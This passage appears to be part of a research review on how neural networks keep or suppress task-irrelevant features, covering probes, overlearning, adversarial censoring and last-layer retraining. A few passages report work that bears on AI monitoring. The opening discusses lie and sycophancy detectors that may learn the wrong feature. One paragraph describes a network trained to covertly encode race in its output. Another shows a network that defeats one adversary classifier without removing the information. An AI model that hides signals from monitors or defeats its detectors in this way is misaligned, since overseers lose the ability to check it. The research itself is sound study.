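which is positive if language causes the larger shift. The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the activations more. In the experiment, the size of this shift predicted a feature's strength well for probes but less well for fine-tuning.

Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore learn to detect an emotional style instead, for example, if all the lies in its training data were written in that style. Making every sentence of the lying passages blatantly false did not reliably solve the problem. Making a losing feature more intense shifted the fine-tuned model's log-odds by 3.7 on average, which was enough to reverse many close contests but not clear ones, and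 it hardly affected the probe.

Naming the intended feature in the prompt worked better, at least for fine-tuning. For example, when the prompt asked the model to classify passages by how many specific numbers they contained, training usually moved it towards that feature. The effect was less consistent for features that were already among the strongest, which had little room to gain. In a much larger model, with 27 billion parameters, naming the feature helped even when that feature was lying. Naming the feature had little effect on the probes, which suggests that it changed how the model used the passage more than how the model represented it. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) had also found that instructions could influence which feature a model followed when the examples in its prompt were ambiguous.

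A single score per feature doesn't fully predict which feature a model will learn. The fine-tuned model learned mood when passages were either confident and happy or hedged and sad, but it learned confidence when they were either hedged and happy or confident and sad. When the two features had similar strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs ended with a model that gave the same answer to almost every input, and so followed neither feature.

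The author estimated an 80% chance that the overall story is correct, but thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. AI systems ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author was most concerned about the passages, which one language model wrote and another checked. Four other models ranked the features similarly, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. The results are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Qwen3-1.7B, but a flaw in the passages could have affected all the models the same way.

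### Features that the output ignores

Behavioural tests can't show whether a network has discarded a feature or still represents it without using it, since the output can be the same either way. Extreme simplicity bias is therefore a claim about which features the output depends on. A network whose output doesn't depend on the photograph in a joined image may still represent the car or truck, just as Du's networks held some information about the photographs that their outputs had not used.

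*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proposes a stronger effect, in which a network forgets complex features once the simple ones are enough. A ResNet-18 trained on images that each joined a digit and a photograph gave outputs that agreed with the digit about 99% of the time. This is consistent with forgetting, but a network that had kept the photograph features and stopped using them would give the same result. The researchers had to track the network's weights during training to look for signs of forgetting, and they describe what they found only as potential evidence.

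## Attributes decoded from networks trained on real tasks

Several studies have decoded attributes that were not in the labels, such as a person's race or who wrote a tweet, from networks trained on ordinary tasks. Hermann and Lampinen could randomise every feature of their images, whereas photographs and tweets have far too many features for anyone to do so. Nearly all of the evidence from these studies concerns what a probe can decode, and much less of it shows what training added or what the network uses.

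### Overlearning

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) call it "overlearning" when a network trained for a simple purpose also learns to recognise things outside that purpose. They were concerned about privacy because some services run a network's early layers on the user's device and send only the activations to a server, which might then infer more about the user than the task requires.

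Networks were trained on seven datasets, and a probe with two hidden layers was fitted to each network's last hidden layer. The table compares the probe's accuracy on new examples with that of always guessing the most common value.

| Task | Attribute | Task accuracy | Guessing the attribute | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 90.4% | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender from a face | Identity | 98.8% | 1.4% | 33.7% |
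| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 91.4% | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Illness index from medical records | Age range | 84.3% | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Author's age from a tweet | Author | 76.2% | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Score from a review | Author | 57.8% | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Identity from a face | Whether two faces come from one photo | 77.3% | 68.5% | 88.0% |

Song and Shmatikov describe the attributes as uncorrelated with the labels. They measured this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (one variable determines the other), and reported values between 0.033 and 0.149 for six of the datasets. At least two of these values look wrong. Each person in the face collection has one gender, and each type of scene is either indoor or outdoor, so the attribute determines the label and V should be 1. The reported values, 0.044 and 0.052, are close to 1/√499 and 1/√364, which the formula gives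 for 500 people and 365 types of scene if one divides by the larger number of categories (minus one) instead of the smaller.

Identity and type of scene are therefore relevant to the task. Recognising a kitchen is one way to tell that a scene is indoors, much as Yang and colleagues' network had to recognise aeroplanes and dogs to give them the same label. But the label itself explains little of the probe's success, because knowing someone's gender can at most double the chance of guessing who they are, from 1.4% to 2.8%.

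If the same error affected the other values, the association between age and the illness label would be substantial, at about 0.42, but the association between race and gender would still be below 0.1. Race in the gender classifier is therefore the best example here of an attribute unrelated to the label.

Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, so race could not predict anything in training. Probes on these networks distinguished four races with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, almost as well as before. A network can evidently carry information about race even when trained on faces of only one. But one would expect the same result if the networks had learned nothing about race, because skin colour is visible in the pixels and random weights can preserve colour well. The study compared its probes with guessing, not with an untrained network, so it does not show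 whether training strengthened or weakened the information about race.

Another of their experiments comes closer to such a comparison. They kept the convolutional layers of a trained gender classifier, added new upper layers, and trained the resulting network to recognise race or identity from a small sample. It beat a network trained from scratch on the same sample by 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points for race and by 7 to 15 points for identity, so training on gender had made these layers a better starting point than random weights. The improvement may come from general detectors for edges and parts of faces rather than anything specific to race. With the medical records, the reused network did worse than one trained from scratch at three of the five sample sizes.

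Little of the information about race seems to reach the output. For *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (2021), researchers trained a gender classifier on the same collection of faces and tried to infer from its output whether a face was white, but they did about as well as guessing. The output could carry this information, because when they deliberately trained a network to covertly encode race in its output, they could recover it with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score for gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.94.

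### Trying to remove the attribute

If a network needs an attribute for its task, removing the attribute should make the network worse at the task. Song and Shmatikov tried two ways of removing it, which they call censoring. In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from a hidden layer while the first network learns its task. The first network minimises

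task loss − γ × adversary's loss

so it benefits when the adversary fails, and γ sets how much. The other method penalises the information that the hidden layer holds about the input and the attribute.

Adversarial training reduced the probe's accuracy for race from 62.2% to 53.3%, but for identity only from 33.7% to 30.2%, and it hardly affected accuracy for gender. With the information penalty, accuracy fell to 10.6% for identity and from 31.0% to 2.3% for type of scene, which is close to chance. The scene network's accuracy on its own task dropped by only 1.6 points.

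Song and Shmatikov also trained a network to make censored activations resemble those of a network trained on the attribute. This raised the accuracy for race from 53.3% back to 59.4%, but the accuracy for type of scene reached only 3.1%. They concluded that censoring cannot suppress overlearned information, and suggested that some tasks may be impossible to learn without it. The scene result does not fit that conclusion, at least for the last hidden layer. The network that identified faces fits it better, since its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 52.0% with one censoring method and to 29.6% with the other.

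Early layers were harder to censor. At the strongest setting, censoring any one of the three convolutional layers of the network trained on gender cut its accuracy by 20 to 45 points, compared with less than one point for either of the upper layers. Gender and identity may rely on the same early features. But the large losses may be due more to the method than to the task, because adversarial training is often unstable and a milder setting removed most of the advantage of reusing the early layers for identity while lowering accuracy by less than three points.

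One proposed explanation for overlearning is the complexity of the training data. Earlier theory suggested that networks find simpler solutions when each class contains few distinct groups, such as photographs of only a few people. With more people in each class, the network would need more general features, which would also be useful for other tasks. In support of this, the hidden layers of gender classifiers moved further from their random starting point when the training photographs showed 500 people than when the same number of photographs showed only 50.

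This is weak support, because the distance a layer has moved doesn't show which features became easier to decode. Rich training also moves the hidden layers far, and it can suppress features. Decoding race from both networks would be a better test.

### Demographics in text classifiers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, controlled the correlation more carefully. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, on about 160,000 tweets. One task was to judge whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and another whether it had mentioned another user. The researchers first removed the emojis and mentions, and balanced the data so that each label appeared equally often with each value of the demographic attribute and guessing the attribute would be right half the time.

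| Task | Attribute | Network trained on the attribute | Probe, balanced training | Probe, unbalanced training | Probe, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 73.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 73.8% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 59.7% | 57.3% |

All the attributes could be decoded after balanced training, though less accurately than from a network trained to predict them. "Race" here mostly means dialect, because the dataset's makers estimated it from the writer's location and words.

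Balancing makes dialect useless on its own, but dialect might still help in combination with other features. If a word expresses approval in one dialect and annoyance in another, a good mood classifier would use the dialect to interpret the word. Dialect would then be relevant in the same way as the background pixel in the lamp example.

The study has no untrained baseline either, but its unbalanced training sets, in which one value of the attribute made up 80% of one class and 20% of the other, give some idea of the effect of training. The researchers still fitted and tested the probes on balanced tweets, so a probe could not succeed by reading the label and guessing the attribute from it. Race became nine points more decodable from the emoji network when race predicted the label, so training did affect how much information about race the network carried, though the decodability of age barely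 changed.

The adversarial results show that a classifier's failure to detect an attribute doesn't mean the network has discarded it. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, as if the attribute had been removed, but a new probe of the same design, fitted after training, reached between 56% and 63%. The network had learned to make that one adversary fail, which is easier than removing the information. Using five adversaries at once reduced the new probe's accuracy for race in the emoji network to 54.8%.

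Larger networks trained on natural data can encode more information. Elazar and Goldberg decoded race with 84.7% accuracy from DeepMoji, a network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to choose among 64 emojis. That is slightly better than their own network trained directly on race, but different groups use emojis differently, so information about race probably helped DeepMoji. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimated the ages of 300 authors from a language model's recurrent state, its running record of the text so far. The average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age. An author's age may help to predict the next word, so this too is a poor test of whether networks learn irrelevant features.

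### Tense, number and a meaningless letter

Ravichander and colleagues got similar results in every kind of network they trained only on past-tense sentence pairs. Even in the simplest, which just adds up a sentence's word vectors, a probe for tense was 82.2% accurate when the network was trained on past-tense pairs and 82.4% when it was trained on ordinary ones. They repeated the experiment for grammatical number, using training sets in which every subject or every object was singular. The probe for the subject's number was 75.7% accurate when all the training subjects were singular and 76.6% with ordinary training pairs.

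Without pretrained word vectors, tense could be decoded from this network with about 61% accuracy, whether or not tense had varied in training. The remaining 11 points above chance might come from training on the task, but an untrained network might also show them, because random vectors still distinguish one word from another and words such as "yesterday" occur more often with one tense than the other.

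Holding a feature constant during training puts less pressure on a network to suppress it than randomising it does. If colour varies at random, a network that names shapes has to give the same answer for red and blue triangles, which puts some pressure on it to reduce the effect of colour. A network trained only on past-tense main verbs, or on faces of one race, gets no training in ignoring tense or race, so information about them in the word vectors or pixels can pass through unchanged. This may be why Ravichander and colleagues found so little change, while Hermann and Lampinen found suppression.

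Ravichander and colleagues trained a network on an artificial task: judging whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. In one version, they inserted a c at a random place after the first letter in half of the strings, chosen at random. The c was task-irrelevant in the strict sense, but a probe could still detect it well above chance, which the researchers call incidental encoding.

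They also varied the number of hidden units from 10 to 600. Smaller networks did the task about equally well, but the c was harder to decode from them, and larger probes did not consistently help. The result shows that an irrelevant feature can survive training and that a smaller network retains less of it. It doesn't show that training strengthened the feature, because a recurrent network with random weights also carries traces of the letters it has processed, and a smaller one has less room for them from the start.

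### Whether the probe did the learning

High probe accuracy has at least three explanations besides the network having learned the attribute, and no single control rules out all of them. The probe may have learned the attribute itself, the attribute may follow from another feature that the network needs, or the attribute may already have been easy to decode from the input.

Researchers use control tasks, which a probe can solve only by memorising, to check whether the probe, rather than the network, learned the attribute. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) fitted probes to ELMo, a 2018 language network, to decode parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept in every sentence.

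| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 points on the random one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Limiting the probe to ten hidden units solved much of this problem with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most common way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

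The control can also change conclusions about a network. Parts of speech were slightly easier to decode from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between this accuracy and accuracy on the control task was larger for the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may arise because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

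Researchers disagree about how much a control task shows. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags are unlike real language. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives an example where the control misleads. Its method scored 94.3% on parts of speech and 74.5% on random tags. This would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the study's other tests had indicated the opposite. Measuring selectivity by subtracting the control score from the real-task score assumes that the representation contributes nothing to the control task, but any representation that identifies the word contributes a great deal.

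*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to convey the labels to someone who has the representations. A probe that has to memorise needs more bits, even if its final accuracy is high. This measure is similar to Marty and colleagues' measure of a feature's complexity, and it depends less on the probe's size than accuracy does.

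Researchers also disagree on how powerful a probe should be. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes how some want the simplest probe, so that the result reflects the representation rather than the probe, while others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the representation. The study starts with a linear decoder and adds capacity step by step, repeating the test with shuffled targets to see how much the decoder can fit without any real structure. This seems the most informative approach for task-irrelevant features. A feature that only the larger decoders recover has become harder to decode, while one that no decoder recovers may be gone.

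Memorisation probably doesn't explain Song and Shmatikov's result on race, since their probe had to classify new faces. But the probe had hidden layers of 256 and 128 units on top of a layer of only 64, so it could have predicted race by combining several weak cues. Song and Shmatikov point out that an earlier study with a linear probe recovered much less from censored networks.

### By-products of useful features

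Suppose a network's task requires it to encode each word's identity. A probe for parts of speech will then do well even if the network doesn't use grammar, because most words usually belong to one part of speech. A control task with random tags doesn't rule this out, since the link between words and parts of speech is real.

One answer is conditional probing, which gives the probe the word's identity and measures how much the representation adds. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, work in the opposite direction, predicting the activations from a list of features. They then drop one feature and measure how much the unexplained variance grows. If grammar were only a by-product of word identity, dropping it would make no difference as long as word identity stayed in the list. In BERT and in speech networks, dropping grammar did increase the unexplained variance, though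 less than dropping word identity did.

They also compared wav2vec2, a speech network trained on unlabeled recordings, before and after further training to transcribe speech. Before this training, a linear probe on the last layer identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy. Afterward, the speaker was harder to decode towards the upper layers, although accuracy stayed above the baseline. Speaker identity also contributed less to the activations, and very little in the top layers.

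This is some of the best evidence for suppression on a real task, because the network serves as its own baseline. Knowing the voice may help to interpret the sounds, so speaker identity is not strictly irrelevant to transcription, and that could be one reason it doesn't disappear.

However, features described in more detail look more important. When Shen and colleagues cut their word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the words' apparent contribution fell by over 40%. They therefore put more trust in comparisons of the same feature across networks. A feature can also be important even if it explains only a small share of the variance, as Lampinen and colleagues' hard features showed.

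### What the input already reveals

Probing studies need an untrained baseline even when they include a control task. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probes passed the usual control, in which classifiers fitted to random labels did no better than chance. But probes on an untrained network scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for all eleven chemical properties.

Training sometimes makes a clear difference. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the individual activation values of three language models for interpretable features. The average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in random copies, where 0.5 is chance. However, these features track the meanings of words, so they are presumably useful for predicting text.

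For text, researchers can also test whether an attribute can be predicted from the input without using the network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control that replaces the hidden states with counts of short character sequences from the input. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies predicted patients' demographic groups from computer-written clinical summaries more often than chance, even though the summaries rarely mentioned race. The classifier probably relied on mentions of illnesses, medicines and social history. A probe that detects race in a network's representation of such a summary may be relying on the same clues.

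*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on language models with control probes on the same models before training, on the words of the prompt alone, and on random numbers. It found that early in training, a probe could decode whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output favoured the matching verb. Even a feature that the task requires can therefore be decodable for a while before the output expresses it properly.

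In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the training loss is sensitive to a decodable feature. They measured what share of the squared gradient of the loss falls along the directions in activation space that a probe uses. If a probe uses 10 of 1,000 directions, 10 random directions would capture 1% of the squared gradient on average, so a share of 4% is two doublings above chance. Concept Energy is this number of doublings minus the number for a control task.

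They followed 12 linguistic features through the training of two language models. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 features in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. For several features, such as parts of speech, Concept Energy later fell while decodability stayed high. A probe's accuracy at the end of training can therefore reflect pressure from the loss that was strongest much earlier. However, all 12 features plausibly help predict the next word, so measuring a strictly irrelevant feature in the same way would better test whether training ever acts on one.

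None of these controls shows that the output depends on the feature. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the broader category a word belongs to was linearly decodable in four language models. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, changing the activations along the decoded directions often only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

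## Interventions that separate what is represented from what is used

Researchers can freeze a network's hidden layers and fit a new output layer to test whether the network still represents a feature that its original output ignores. They can also delete a feature from the activations to see whether the output depends on it.

### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations below it. In last-layer retraining, researchers train a network as usual, replace its last layer, and train only the new layer on a small set of examples in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. If the new classifier follows the core feature, the last hidden layer must already have contained that feature in a form that can be recovered with a weighted sum.

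The earlier network answers "triangle" when 2c + s is positive. If c (colour) and s (shape) are its last two hidden units, refitting the output weights on images with random colours would reduce the weight on c to zero, and the network would then name blue triangles and red squares correctly. If the hidden layer contained only c, refitting these weights would not help.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, applied this to Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background and reported the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. Refitting the last layer raised it from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the training images showed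 blond men. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The gains were smaller on two text tasks, from 65.9% to 74.7% and from 55.6% to 70.1%.

There were too few refitting images to teach a network to recognise birds. When the researchers retrained every layer on the balanced Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

They also tested the original networks, without refitting, on birds against a plain grey background:

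| Training images | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds recognised the birds well once the background was removed. Its errors on normal images came from the background's influence on the output. In one trained network, the score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the background could outweigh the bird without making the bird harder to recognise.

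Swapping the roles gave a similar result. A network trained to name the background in images where the bird always matched it had a worst-group accuracy of 36.1% on normal images and 92.7% on images without birds.

### Networks that get every conflict wrong

Kirichenko and colleagues also looked for core features in networks whose answers never depended on them. Their images, called Dominoes, had two halves. The top half showed the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was another digit (7 or 9), a piece of clothing (coat or dress) or a photograph (car or truck). They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on each of the three datasets.

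When the top digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%, consistent with the extreme simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues described. But a refitted last layer could identify the lower digit with 99% accuracy, and also did well on images of clothing.

A control experiment makes this result less impressive. The researchers trained networks on the top digits alone, then refitted the last layer on the full images. Although the networks had not seen the core feature before the refit, the refitted layer identified it with 92.5% accuracy for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for photographs. Detectors for pen strokes presumably also respond to the outline of a coat. When the shortcut was perfect, training on the full images clearly beat this control for the lower digits but did about the same for clothing and photographs.

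When the shortcut failed in even 1% of the training images, refitting beat the control on all three sets and nearly matched a network trained on the core feature alone. This is consistent with the linear model of gradient starvation, in which the few conflicting examples keep increasing the core weight after the network has fitted the rest.

In another test, colour was the shortcut for classifying handwritten digits. When colour matched the label in 99.5% of training images, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%. When colour matched in every image, refitting raised it from 0% to 77.3%. A network trained on randomly coloured digits reached 94.5%. These results show that the hidden layer kept information about the digits. They don't show how much of that information training had added, because there was no control like the one for Dominoes.

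### What ImageNet contributes

Most of the networks for Waterbirds and CelebA had already trained on ImageNet, so they could recognise many objects before they saw a spurious correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two stages of training:

| Training before refitting | Waterbirds, worst group after refitting | CelebA, worst group after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the task | 92.9% | 88.3% |
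| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The task only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, refitting succeeded almost entirely because of ImageNet pretraining. Without it, the refitted network did little better than guessing between the two kinds of bird, probably because there were only about 4,800 training images. The Waterbirds result is therefore mainly evidence that further training on biased data leaves existing bird features intact. CelebA is better evidence that a network can learn a core feature alongside a shortcut, because refitting worked well there without ImageNet pretraining. In pretrained networks, training on the CelebA task raised the refitted accuracy by 15 points.

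Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found a starker case. A large network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, which includes many of the Waterbirds species, reached 94.0% after refitting, with no prior training on Waterbirds. Training it on Waterbirds before refitting raised this only to 94.3%. They concluded that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features.

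They also measured how well the spurious feature could be decoded before and after training on the task. In many networks trained to recognise blond hair, gender became less decodable, although it helped to predict the label. Training on Waterbirds or satellite images had no consistent effect on how decodable the spurious feature was. Training can thus suppress even a predictive feature. Hermann and Lampinen found the same with simpler images, though their baseline was a network with random weights and the baseline here was a pretrained network.

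### Robust training mostly changes the last layer

Several training methods aim to stop networks from relying on shortcuts. One of the most successful, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. One might expect it to work by improving the representation of the core feature.

Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer of networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for standard training, but changed it only from 90.6% to 90.0% for group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, no robust method beat standard training by more than one or two points after refitting. Refitting also failed to improve the best group DRO networks on most datasets, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal.

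The same distinction helps explain why robust methods often need to stop training early. In long runs, worst-group accuracy fell, but refitting the last layer could largely restore it, because the network still represented the core feature even though it had come to rely more on the spurious one. Weight decay also seems to act partly on the last layer. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest afterwards.

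However, retraining the last layer can't correct everything. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted only the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures whose original textures had been replaced. On images with conflicting shape and texture, the share of answers that followed shape rose from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81%.

### When the core feature is noisier than the shortcut

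In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, while the background doesn't match the label 5% of the time. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) argue in *Freeze then Train* that refitting works only when the core feature is more reliable than the spurious one, as it is here.

In their model, the label is a number y, equal to a core signal plus noise with variance η_c². The spurious input in training is y plus noise with variance η_s². The combination with the lowest training error gives the core signal a weight of

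α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

and the spurious input a weight of 1 − α. After training, the spurious input carries only noise.

A network with one hidden unit shows why refitting can fail. Suppose the core signal has a variance of 10. If η_c² is 1 and η_s² is 4, then α is 0.8, and the unit computes 0.8 times the core signal plus 0.2 times the spurious input. Refitting can only rescale this mixture, but the best rescaling gives an error just 1.24 times the minimum. If η_c² is 4 and η_s² is 1, then α is 0.2, and the unit's output is mostly the spurious input. Amplifying the core signal then also amplifies the noise, and the error is 2.5 times the minimum.

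Ye and colleagues proved similar limits for linear networks with many hidden units, as long as there are far fewer units than inputs. When the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one, the error after refitting is at most 1 + η_c²/η_s² times the minimum. When the core feature is noisier, the error can grow in proportion to the same ratio.

They then further trained pretrained image networks on data with some labels flipped, and compared refitted accuracy before and after. On Dominoes images, training raised accuracy by 6.7 points when the photographs were less noisy than the digits, but lowered it by as much as 12 points when they were noisier. On Waterbirds, training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with perfect labels, but lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% of the labels no longer matched the bird. On CelebA, the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 but stayed positive.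 Because the comparison uses the same network before and after training, it is good evidence that training can suppress a core feature.

The proposed remedy is to freeze some of the pretrained features, chosen without using the labels, and train the rest. On Waterbirds with 10% noise, this raised worst-group accuracy after refitting from 87.6% to 92.4%.

### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried refitting on photographs of skin lesions. Almost half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. For refitting and testing, the researchers pasted patches into some of the malignant images.

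| Lesion | Accuracy before refitting | Accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Benign, without patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Malignant, without patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |

Worst-group accuracy may have improved because the refitting data contained a larger share of malignant images, rather than because the network stopped relying on patches. Malignant images made up 12% of the training set but half of the 240 images available for refitting. That change alone would make the network classify more images as malignant, which would also explain the 17-point drop in accuracy on benign lesions without a patch.

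The patches still affected the network's answers after refitting. A pasted patch now made the network more likely to call a malignant lesion malignant, whereas before it had made almost no difference. The new layer may have learned to recognise pasted patches, since every malignant image with a patch in the refitting data had a pasted one.

Le and colleagues found further signs of the problem in heat maps of individual hidden units. Some units responded to the lesion and others to the patch, much like the separate subnetworks in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. A third group responded to the lesion when there was no patch but switched to the patch when there was one. Refitting kept some of these mixed units. A new output layer can subtract the patch from a unit that adds the two signals, provided another unit isolates the patch, but it can't recover the lesion from a unit that stops responding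 to it when the patch is present. Le and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to other datasets and the heat maps may be inaccurate.

### Retraining with learned directions blocked

If the hidden layer lacks the core feature, the network has to train again. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* tests a way to make each new network learn something different. After each round of training, the method finds the three input directions that each weight matrix amplifies most. A new network then trains from fresh weights on the same data, but it can't use those directions or any blocked in earlier rounds.

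The test used images that pair a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. In the first round, swapping the digit made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the photograph changed almost nothing. In late rounds, swapping the photograph caused errors on more than 60% of images, and swapping the digit had much less effect. The networks fitted the training data almost perfectly in every round, but their errors on new images rose as they relied more on the photographs. Simplicity bias had therefore kept the first network from using a feature that the same architecture could learn and use.

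The first network may still have had information about the photographs. A linear probe on the middle layers of five networks from early rounds told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for late rounds. The late-round figure varied by about four points, so the evidence that the later hidden layers contained more information is weak, and much weaker than the evidence that the answers changed.

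The method did not scale well. In larger image networks, a linear probe trained on the combined hidden layers of ten networks scored 30.4% on a related task with blocked directions, and 29.8% when the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The blocked networks may have learned the same features in a different arrangement of hidden units. Directly penalising similarity between the networks' representations worked better for images but brought no gain for language models.

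### Deleting a feature and watching the output

The opposite intervention starts with a feature that a probe can decode and tests whether the network needs it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT, a language network that predicts words from their context, in *Amnesic Probing*. They fitted a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then removed the directions the probe used from the last hidden layer's activations. They repeated both steps on what was left until a new probe did little better than always guessing the most common value. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer.

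Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly when the words were visible in its input. The table shows accuracy after deletion, along with the control that removes the same number of random directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common value | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property deleted | Word accuracy, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
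| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could decode where phrases start and end, but deleting this information did not make the predictions worse. Deleting information about broad parts of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while random deletion lowered it by less than five. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of deletion.

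The sixth property, a word's grammatical role in its sentence, shows a limit of the method. Deleting it removed 738 directions and reduced word accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also reduced it to 12.3%. Most of the damage therefore came from removing so much of the layer.

Deleting a property can also remove other properties that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct value of the deleted property back to the network and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical role, so deleting grammatical role had also removed other useful information.

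The phrase result also depends on whether the input hides the words BERT has to predict. BERT is trained to predict hidden words, which is harder than reproducing visible ones. When words were hidden, deleting information about phrase endings from the last layer lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random deletion. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when predicting hidden words. Earlier layers may also have used them to compute other features, which deletion from the last layer can't reveal.

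### Recovering a silent feature

A network can also stop outputting a feature while still representing it internally. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed 16 independent features into four hidden units. After ordinary training, they penalised the output for one feature, B, until it stayed near zero.

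The final ReLU can hide a useful signal. Suppose the score for B is 0.5m − 0.6, where m is the strength of B and lies between 0.2 and 1. The score is always negative, so the ReLU outputs zero. Changing the constant from −0.6 to −0.05 gives outputs between 0.05 and 0.45, which increase with m.

In 100 networks whose encoders (the weights that compress the input) had stayed fixed, the researchers restored only this constant, the bias, to its earlier value. The output's average score for ranking inputs with B above inputs without it rose from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The recovery was partial. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

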